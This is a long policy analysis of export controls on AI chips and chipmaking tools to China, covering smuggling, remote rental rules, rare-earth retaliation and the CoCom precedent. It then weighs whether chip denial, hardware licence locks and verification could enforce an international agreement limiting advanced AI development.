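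Chinese buyers also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted more than two years after it restricted processors. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that they had acquired about 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's main AI processors at eight stacks each. Without that stockpile, CXMT's poor yields would have hurt Huawei much more.

Huawei also had a stock of processors that TSMC had made in Taiwan for another Chinese company, apparently without knowing that they would go to Huawei. TSMC stopped making them in 2024 after an outside laboratory found one in a Huawei product. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in 2025 that government officials put the number of these processors at more than two million. Some of the chips that CSIS counted as Chinese production may therefore have been made in Taiwan, which would help explain why its figure is so much higher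 than Kessler's.

Finished chips are fairly easy to smuggle, because a useful number of them fits in a shoebox. Journalists have traced about 1 billion dollars' worth of smuggled Nvidia chips since the start of Trump's second term, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. At 30,000 dollars each (a rough guess), that would be about 33,000 chips, or less than 1 per cent of China's total. The true amount is probably higher, since journalists cannot find every shipment. American officials say a Chinese buyer can set up a front company in days, while investigators may take years to expose it.

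Chinese companies probably gained access to many more advanced chips by renting them abroad than by smuggling them. An American rule of October 2023 barred sales of these chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not make clear whether this covered sales to a data centre in Malaysia that rented its chips to a Chinese company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that many lawyers thought it did not, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. The Commerce Department now maintains that such rentals were illegal all along.

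In mid-November, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a new rule on remote access to chips. It requires a licence to send chips to any data centre that gives a company based in China, or one with a Chinese parent, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is tiny next to a cluster of 100,000 chips. The rule counts the capacity of linked data centres together, so that companies cannot avoid it by splitting work between them. It also covers chips already installed if the owner later rents them to a Chinese company. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

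The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by 44 to 62 billion dollars in the following year. Nvidia had sold China only 2.4 billion dollars' worth of licensed chips in its latest quarter. The forecast may include sales to buyers with no Chinese customers, and Nvidia expects other buyers to take the chips. Even so, Chinese companies may have been getting several times as much American computing power through foreign data centres as through legal imports.

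### The missing EUV machine and the Chinese prototype

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML's executives that the US government believed one of their EUV machines could be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never sent China an EUV machine, or any part specially designed for one. Gore-Langton notes that each machine weighs about 180 tonnes, and ASML thinks it would be almost impossible to move and run one without the company noticing.

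No one has published evidence for the claim. Senior American officials, speaking anonymously, mentioned exports of "EUV-related equipment" but said the information was too sensitive to share. ASML denies the exports. The United States had raised similar suspicions before. Until someone produces evidence, ASML's more detailed account seems more likely to be right.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese researchers, led by former ASML engineers, had developed a prototype EUV machine that could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. CSIS had earlier described a Huawei effort that aimed for production in 2026 and large volumes in 2027, dates that now look optimistic.

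Producing the light is an achievement, and it makes a complete copy of the machine less far-fetched than it seemed a few years ago. The mirrors are still a problem, and a factory needs a machine that prints well over a hundred wafers an hour for months without drifting. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype to chips on the market. The Chinese team may be faster, since it knows that the method works and has people who have done it before.

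If China could otherwise have bought EUV machines from 2019, and its own machines produce working chips between 2028 and 2030, the refusal to sell them will have delayed it by roughly nine to eleven years. Volume production would come later.

### Does refusal speed up domestic substitution?

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, warned in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines. Zhang (2026) relays the warning from Reuters in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Dassen argues that Chinese factories would rather have an ASML machine than a worse Chinese one, so Chinese toolmakers sell little and get little practice. Once ASML cannot sell to China, he argues, those toolmakers have a guaranteed market, and engineers in working factories will help them fix their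 machines' faults.

ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China, so it would oppose the bill in any case, but its view has some independent support. Bernstein estimates that Chinese companies' share of the chipmaking tools sold in China rose from less than 10 per cent in 2021 to more than 25 per cent in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. A lithography specialist who writes under a pseudonym told the paper that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines, they would probably pass to a Chinese lithography company, which could hire ASML's local staff. Western toolmakers would also lose the Chinese revenue that helps pay for their research.

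Those who favour refusal reply that China would replace foreign suppliers anyway. It set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, five years before the Netherlands stopped the EUV sale. It also came to dominate solar panels and batteries, which nobody was refusing to sell it. Perhaps the best evidence for this side is that China kept out H200 chips that its own companies wanted to buy and the United States was willing to sell. If China will stop buying as soon as it can, selling to it now earns money but does not keep it dependent.

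Both sides seem to be partly right. The Chinese government wanted to replace foreign tools long before the controls, but seven years after it created its fund, Chinese chipmakers were still buying more than 90% of their tools abroad. They turned more to Chinese tools after the refusals began. The fear of losing foreign tools apparently did more to change what companies bought than the government's efforts had, though subsidies also grew in those years, so the controls may not be the only cause.

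How much this matters depends on the tool. China has no EUV machines and is many years behind, so even a stronger domestic effort would leave a long gap. It already has 340 DUV machines that it can keep using, and a ban on further sales would give Chinese lithography firms their first large market. Supporters of the MATCH Act can fairly answer that China has those 340 machines because the bloc kept selling them for years after deciding to restrain Chinese chipmaking, and that every further sale adds to China's output of AI chips. Their case is strongest if Chinese DUV machines are still far from ready. Xiang Ligang, the head of a Chinese technology industry alliance, told Global Times that he expected them to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030.

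### China's rare-earth controls

The rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Chinese mines produce most of the world's supply, and Chinese refineries process over 90 per cent of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China has similar control over gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. This gives China a way to retaliate that the Soviet Union never had.

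| Began | What China restricted | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and tightened checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Required licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| October 2025 | Added five more rare earths, related technology, some battery materials, and foreign goods that contain Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

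China took each step in response to an American one. The 2024 ban came after the United States restricted memory and more chipmaking tools, and the April 2025 licences came after Trump's worldwide tariffs. The licences had an effect within weeks, and in May 2025 Ford briefly stopped work at a Chicago car plant because it could not get magnets. By August the United States had again allowed sales of the H20 and chip design software to China.

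China's October 2025 rare earth controls borrowed the American method of claiming authority over goods made abroad. After Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in South Korea later that month, China suspended the controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted Chinese firms. On 9 November 2026, a day before China's suspension was due to end, China extended it by two months while negotiating a wider trade deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

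A week later the United States issued its rule on rented chips. China threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it also extended the suspension of its gallium and germanium ban. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China had kept the controls themselves. Buyers still need licences, and a separate ban on sales to the American military continues.

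China has mostly used these minerals to put pressure on American industry as a whole, which is closer to punishment than to denial. A shortage of magnets at a car factory does not prevent Nvidia from designing chips, but it makes the American refusals less dependable, because the US government may trade those refusals away to end the shortage, as it apparently did in 2025. As usually happens with this kind of leverage, each new Chinese restriction gives other countries a reason to pay for refineries of their own. They can do so because rare-earth ores are fairly common, although the refineries will take years to build.

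### How long the suppliers might stay together

The United States and its allies have refused to sell technology to a rival before. From 1949 to 1994, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, kept lists of technology that its members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. The United States, most other NATO countries and Japan belonged to CoCom, which met regularly in Paris but was not based on a treaty. *Hard Then, Harder Now* compares CoCom in detail with the controls on China and predicts that the present effort will have more trouble.

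CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its lists were short. Then the United States began to widen them. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, it wanted its partners to restrict even personal computers, which anyone could buy in a shop. Members also asked for exceptions for their own companies, and these reached thousands a year during the détente of the 1970s. Toshiba at first refused to sell the Soviet Union the machines that later helped make Soviet submarines quieter, but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar ones.

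Nobody knows how much CoCom achieved, and the official estimates are hard to reconcile. An American official who ran the controls estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to a lead of two to five years over the Soviet Union in electronics. The Defense Department later calculated that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s, and that Soviet spying and smuggling had cut it to between four and six years by the mid-1980s. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its planned economy made poor use of the technology it got. Factory managers had quotas to meet, and trying out a new machine could make them miss one. Chinese companies face competition and have been much better at learning from foreign technology, so leaks may help China much more than they helped the Soviet Union.

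The allies also have less reason to cooperate now. CoCom's members had joined military alliances against the Soviet Union, and trade with its bloc was at most a tenth of their total. The Netherlands faces no direct military threat from China. South Korea and Taiwan are close enough to fear China's army, and they also fear trade retaliation because China is their largest trading partner. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and leaves each member to make its own decisions, so the United States negotiates with its partners one at a time. Chinese buyers have used the resulting delays to stockpile.

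The article probably underrates one difference that favours the present suppliers. Many companies in several countries could make a good milling machine, but only ASML can make an EUV machine, and no French firm can undercut it. CoCom also lasted 45 years despite its quarrels, which suggests that allies can resent a system of controls for decades without leaving it. Today's allies are complying for now. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to China after the American rules of November 2026.

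*Hard Then, Harder Now* warns against widening the refusal and imposing it on allies who object, and the MATCH Act would do both. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and the bill would stop it from adding capacity for those as well as for AI processors. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, responded that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters. The European Commission also wants Congress to drop the bill, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise it with Trump at a summit in Miami in mid-December.

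The EUV refusal has held for seven years without any known exception. The Dutch also give up much less under it than they would under the DUV ban, which would lose ASML customers it already supplies. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, so it has no EUV sales there to lose, and it has plenty of buyers elsewhere.

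## Whether chip denial could make AI restraint enforceable

The United States and its allies have refused China chips and chipmaking tools mainly to stay ahead of it. If they used the same leverage to enforce AI restraint, how well it worked would depend on whom they were trying to restrain.

Chip denial would probably work best against countries outside an agreement. Very few countries can make AI chips, and if the United States, its allies and China all joined, an outsider would have almost nowhere to buy them. The Washington powers had a similar advantage over countries outside their treaty.

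A member that cheats is a harder case, because refusing to sell it more chips does not remove the ones it already has, and it may need only months to train a dangerous system on those. For example, if a country had 5 million AI chips, made none itself, and lost a fifth of its stock to wear each year (all invented numbers), it would still have 4 million a year after its suppliers cut it off completely.

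The bloc might also use its position to start negotiations. It could offer to sell what it now withholds, or wait for the rival to fall so far behind that it finds a limit on both sides attractive. In 1921 Admiral Katō favoured a treaty because he expected Japan to do worse without one. Chinese leaders might come to a similar view, but in late 2026 their companies were still only months behind.

### Chips and chipmaking tools in a draft agreement

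*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. It was written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears superintelligence could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its Executive Council. Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring.

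The draft has different rules for selling chips and for selling the tools that make them.

| Sale or transfer | Between members | To a country outside |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumed allowed, but tracked | Presumed refused |
| Tools for making AI chips | Allowed only if the whole Executive Council agrees | Presumed refused |
| Other advanced chips and the tools for them | Unrestricted | Only with permission |

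Scher and colleagues are stricter about chipmaking tools than about chips because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making chips for much longer. They worry that a country might join an agreement, buy the tools, build its own chip industry and then leave. The Washington Treaty, by contrast, restricted the transfer of warships but not the sale of machines for making their parts.

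The Council could also cap the number of AI chips that members make each year, so that none could stockpile them for a sudden breach. A departing member would have to give twelve months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking tools. Japan, by contrast, kept all its shipyards and arsenals when it left the Washington Treaty.

Because the Council acts only by consensus, both the United States and China would have a veto. If the Netherlands joined, China could apparently stop ASML from selling an EUV machine to Intel. This would give China a say over American chip supplies, which it has never had. But the veto is only a legal right, so if the United States broke the agreement, ASML could still ship the machine and China could not physically stop it.

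The need for consensus also weakens the penalties. The Council can order a violator to give up hardware and can call for sanctions or an inspection at short notice. But under the current draft, the United States or China could apparently block any of these steps against itself. The draft lets a member act alone as a last resort, with sabotage or even military strikes on data centres. Enforcement between the two largest powers would therefore depend less on chip supply than on a threat of force.

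### A power that only one side holds

The main objection to using chip denial to enforce AI restraint is that it binds only the side whose chip supply can be cut off. The United States could restrict chip sales further if China broke a limit, but China could not stop TSMC from making chips for Nvidia if the United States broke it.

China could hold back rare earths, but that would not keep American companies from training AI. The Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could do much more, but they rely on American protection, so it is hard to imagine them shutting down the American AI industry at China's request.

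American companies have most of the world's AI computing power and the best models, so if a dangerous system appears in the next few years, it will quite possibly be an American one. Enforcement that cannot reach the United States misses the country where a breach would probably be most dangerous, and it gives China little reason to sign an agreement. The naval powers had no such imbalance of supply.

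One reply is that an agreement could create the missing half of the power. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a situation in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can stop it by withholding them. To be cautious, however, Finke assumes that the signatories cannot halt each other and that a country complies mainly to protect its reputation.

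Scher and colleagues describe several ways to arrange this, though their draft does not require any of them. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres to shut them down permanently. New chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep running. Or countries could put their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the agreement.

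Ansari describes a design for chips that need a licence to keep running. Each chip would contain thousands of tiny security blocks holding an allowance of computation, which would run down as the chip worked. When it ran out, the chip would need a new licence, signed with a secret key. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the transistors in an Nvidia H100. If every licence needed both an American and a Chinese signature, China could stop an American data centre by declining to sign.

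Deciding who should be able to shut down the chips is difficult. If both governments have to agree to a shutdown, the one that cheats will refuse. If either can do it alone, each has a weapon against the other's economy, and perhaps its armed forces, that it might be tempted to use in a crisis over something else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. A panel that included third countries might work, with a shutdown requiring, say, three of five votes. But the United States and China would both have to trust that panel with much of their computing power.

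They would also have to trust the chips. American companies design most AI chips and TSMC makes them, so Chinese inspectors would want proof that American chips would really stop without their signature, and that Washington had no hidden way to stop Chinese ones. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with relying on features built into chips.

### How far the hardware exists

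Nobody seems to have built a chip with such a lock that could withstand a determined government. The H100 already has counters that record how much calculation it does, but Ansari thinks they are the weakest basis for a treaty, because engineers designed them to find faults and the chip's owner can access them through its internal software. Ansari reports an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip metering, which would then take about four more years to become common enough.

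If the firms began in earnest at the start of 2027, the locks would reach widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. People close to China's EUV project expect working chips from its prototype around 2030. The bloc might therefore finish fitting locks to the world's chips just as China was becoming able to make advanced chips without them.

Scher and colleagues are a little more hopeful about chips already in use. They think that once governments know where the chips are, engineers might fit them with controls in one to two years. Until the controls are ready, they would keep inspectors in the data centres or have the chips switched off.

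An agreement could start with other kinds of checking. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. One is security features in the chips, and two use attached devices that tap the traffic between chips or measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that a government could get around the ch
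ip features and devices until researchers have made much more progress. The methods that rely on people need much less preparation, but it is unclear how well they work, because that depends on how loyal the people helping to cheat are and how well they lie.

None of these six layers necessarily gives anyone the power to stop a forbidden training run. Inspectors who find one can report it, and the other government then has to decide what to do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine checking with control through hardware locks, a worldwide register of chips, export controls and production caps. Export controls already exist, and governments could perhaps introduce production caps fairly quickly, but Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that not all the hardware locks are ready. Without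 them, the button would block new chips but would not shut off those already in use.

### How a compute gap buys time

Even without a key, a country might keep to an agreement if it expected the other side to notice a breach and respond in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a case in which two countries agree to pause while one is six months behind the other, and the follower then secretly resumes work. It estimates how long the leader would have to respond before the follower caught up.

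The follower makes progress through its own research and by learning from what the leader has already done. The second source dries up as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to learn. In the simplest version of the model, where the follower's own research goes at a steady speed, the catch-up time is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

T is the time in months, and G is the gap when the leader stops. Each month, the follower's own research closes the gap by an amount a, and learning from the leader closes a share δ of the remaining gap.

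Suppose that each month the follower's own research closes 3.4 per cent of the original gap, while learning closes 13.3 per cent of what remains. Before the leader stopped, the follower was advancing by about 16.7 per cent of the gap a month, so it was six months behind. But once the leader has stopped, the follower takes 12 months to catch up (T = 12). It closes about 69 per cent of the gap in the first six months, then needs another six to close the rest, mostly through its own research.

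Gan's fuller version, in which research speeds up as AI improves, also has a catch-up time of 12.0 months. Both the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the other numbers to fit them. The model adds estimates of how the catch-up time changes under other conditions. In the model, a follower with as much compute as the leader that relies entirely on its own research would close the same six-month lag in 4.4 months.

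A compute gap therefore delays a follower, and refusing to sell chips is one way to keep the gap open. The delay may be shorter than the contrast between 12.0 and 4.4 months suggests. In Gan's main case, the follower does its own research at only 13 per cent of the leader's speed. Research speed in the model grows with the square root of compute, so if compute alone explained the difference, the follower would have less than 2 per cent of the leader's compute. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 gave China about a fifth of the American total in AI supercomputers, which in the model would give a research speed of about 45 per cent of the leader's. Gan's nearest case, at 42 per cent, has a catch-up time of 7.6 months.

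Gan also tests several ways to slow the follower. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months to the catch-up time. Under the square-root rule, that would require cutting its research compute by about 44 per cent. Halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months, and halving the rate at which it learns from the leader adds 2.9. In this model, better secrecy at American laboratories would delay the follower more than a fairly severe chip shortage would. Chip denial would compare better if the follower relied mainly on its own research.

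The window shrinks during a pause, even if both countries comply and the gap between their models stays the same. Gan assumes that both keep installing chips and that their compute doubles every six months. A country that breaks the agreement in its second year therefore has much more compute than it had when the pause began.

Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 for cooperation, 1.0 for a race and 3.2 for a successful secret breach. If the other side catches the breach in time, it restarts its own work and both are back in the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection reaches about 32 per cent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the window for catching a breach gets shorter, each country needs more monitoring to keep the same chance of detection.

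| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Value of the agreement to each country, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Both countries would rather race once the value falls below 1.0, which happens after 18.9 months in this example. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause.

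Gan chose the model's values, and says that no evidence guides some of them, so these dates are not forecasts. Other assumptions lead to quite different results. With the model's own very high estimate of the danger in a race, an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather lose its lead than restart the race. Its threat to respond is then empty, and the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. A deterrent that just makes cheating unprofitable is also weak for this purpose, because a country that cheats anyway still has a 68 per cent chance of getting away with it.

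In Gan's model, the leader responds by restarting its own AI development. It tries to out-build its rival, much as the naval powers would have done. Chip denial helps only by giving the leader more time to notice and restart.

Control over supply could also be used to cap chip production for everyone, like the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues. In the model, the window shrinks because compute keeps growing, so a cap could slow or stop this. The United States and its allies could impose it through the same few factories, but they would have to apply it to their own customers, and Nvidia and TSMC would lose far more sales than they have over China.

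### Installed chips and better algorithms

The bloc cannot recall chips it has already sold, or those that China has made or smuggled. Cutting off supply after a breach may also come too late to affect it. Finke notes that the fastest-built data centre for frontier AI took about four months to construct, so a country with enough stored chips could be using them before most supply measures had any effect.

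The draft would give members 120 days to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into facilities that inspectors can visit, so that the chips are found before anyone cheats. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. They would need about a week to do 10²² calculations and two years to do 10²⁴, so a group below the limit could not easily complete a forbidden run. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think anything below 100 might be quite difficult to find.

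This could work, but it relies mainly on monitoring, and chip denial only supports it. Export records would help inspectors work out how many chips to look for, and control over new production would keep the total from growing undetected. *If Anyone Builds It*, the companion website to a book that argues for such an agreement, proposes halting AI chip production altogether if governments cannot monitor it or prevent smuggling.

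Better algorithms are a more serious problem in the long run. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 41 in five years. Spies can probably find a data centre that holds 10,000 chips, but they probably could not find the few racks needed for 41.

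Some advances come suddenly, such as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which alone may have cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the permitted limit as methods improve, based on tests of what models can do with a given amount of computation. This keeps the limit meaningful but requires inspectors to look for ever smaller groups of chips. The draft goes further and bans the research itself. Enforcing this would depend on watching people, and a few researchers with ordinary computers are much harder to watch than a chip factory.

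Better algorithms weaken chip denial, but how much depends on what the bloc denying the chips wants. If it wants to stay ahead in a race, denial keeps some of its value, because better algorithms help everyone and the side with more chips still leads. If it wants to stop anyone from ever reaching a particular dangerous ability, denial gets weaker every year, because reaching that ability takes fewer chips.

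### Why a dependent country might refuse to sign

Under the draft agreement, China would need American consent to buy chipmaking tools even after it joined. The draft also restricts research that advances the manufacture of AI chips, which seems to cover China's work on its own EUV machine. China would therefore give up its best way to end its dependence on foreign tools, while the United States would keep its alliances with the countries that make them. By contrast, Katō could accept a smaller fleet in 1922 partly because Japan kept everything it needed to build a larger one later.

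Supporters can reply that China is already denied these tools, so it would lose less than it seems. As a member, it could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval. It would also have a veto over tool sales to everyone else, and American companies would have to stop too. If Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence might kill everyone, they might see these terms as a good bargain.

The bloc can safely offer chips, but China does not seem to want them very much, since it kept most of the approved H200s out of the mainland. China would probably value EUV machines far more. If the bloc sold those, however, it would give up its most durable leverage in return for a promise, and could not get it back if China later changed its mind.

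One compromise might be to supply China from jointly inspected factories in a third country, so that it had dependable access to chips without owning the tools. But China would still have to trust the other owners to keep delivering, and its experience since 2019 gives it little reason to.

### Whether anyone would believe the purpose

A threat to cut off supplies can enforce a limit only if the other side believes that complying will keep the supplies coming. The American record makes that hard to believe. The United States has restricted chip sales to slow China's armed forces and AI industry, then allowed sales of some of the same chips in return for money or minerals. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the restrictions would continue whatever China did about AI safety.

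The two governments' 2025 bargains over export controls support this suspicion, because they do not seem to have included limits on either country's AI development. As of early December 2026, no published agreement between governments appears to make chip supply depend on AI restraint.

Congress may make it harder to link chip sales to AI restraint. The proposed ban on selling Blackwell chips to China would keep a president from allowing sales in exchange for magnets, but it could also prevent allowing them in exchange for restraint. The proposed requirement to track exported chips would be more useful to an agreement, because inspectors need to know where the chips are.

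The best reply to this distrust is that chip controls can serve a new purpose, whatever the motives behind them were. An agreement could specify in advance which breach stops which supplies, who decides that a breach has happened, and when deliveries resume. The United States could also show it was serious by accepting inspectors in its own data centres first. Because this would be a concession, it might persuade China more than a statement would.

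### The sceptics and the Washington Treaty

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argued in a 2023 study that AI bans and pauses would be futile because many countries would never give up AI capabilities while their adversaries were advancing. He also thought a global regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work, though he saw some value in communication between countries and in narrower agreements on malicious uses.

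Sceptics argue that a training run is easier to hide than a missile or a battleship, and that the same data centre can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next. They add that cheating would be harder for an open society, whose employees talk to journalists, than for an authoritarian one, which could order its engineers to keep quiet. In their view, inspectors would also need access to some of the world's most valuable secrets. If inspection failed, the remaining remedy would be an attack on a nuclear power's data centres, which might cause the kind of catastrophe the agreement was meant to prevent.

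Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement, even if it succeeded, would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative is worse. Someone who thinks extinction is much less likely, or who expects AI to cure diseases soon, could reject the agreement.

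Both sides draw on the Washington Treaty in their arguments. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for making countries declare what they own and for setting limits below what they already have, since the parties had to scrap dozens of ships. They add that a precedent shows only that governments can agree to something, not that it will work.

Sceptics see the treaty more as a warning. Costlow's essay on its hundredth anniversary, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, emphasises how much American shipbuilding did to bring the other powers to an agreement. On this reading, a country should build up its strength before negotiating, which for AI would mean building more data centres rather than pausing. Sceptics can also point to the cheating on ship sizes, which mostly drew no response, and to how easily Japan left the treaty.

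The limits on battleships nevertheless held for almost fifteen years without inspectors, so cheating does not have to ruin an agreement. The danger depends on whether small breaches can decide the outcome. An overweight cruiser could not win a war, but a secret improvement in algorithms might be decisive, which is a reason to think an AI agreement would be more fragile than the naval one.

The sceptics' best historical example may be Britain, which kept to the treaty, let most of its armour capacity go, and then struggled to rearm. A paused AI company would keep its chips but could lose its best researchers and some of its skill. Gan's main example assumes that the leader can restart immediately. If restarting takes one month, the last date on which the agreement can hold falls from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it takes two, to month 10.9. To make its threat to restart credible, a country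 would have to keep its laboratories staffed and ready throughout the pause, as the Admiralty tried to do with its armour works.
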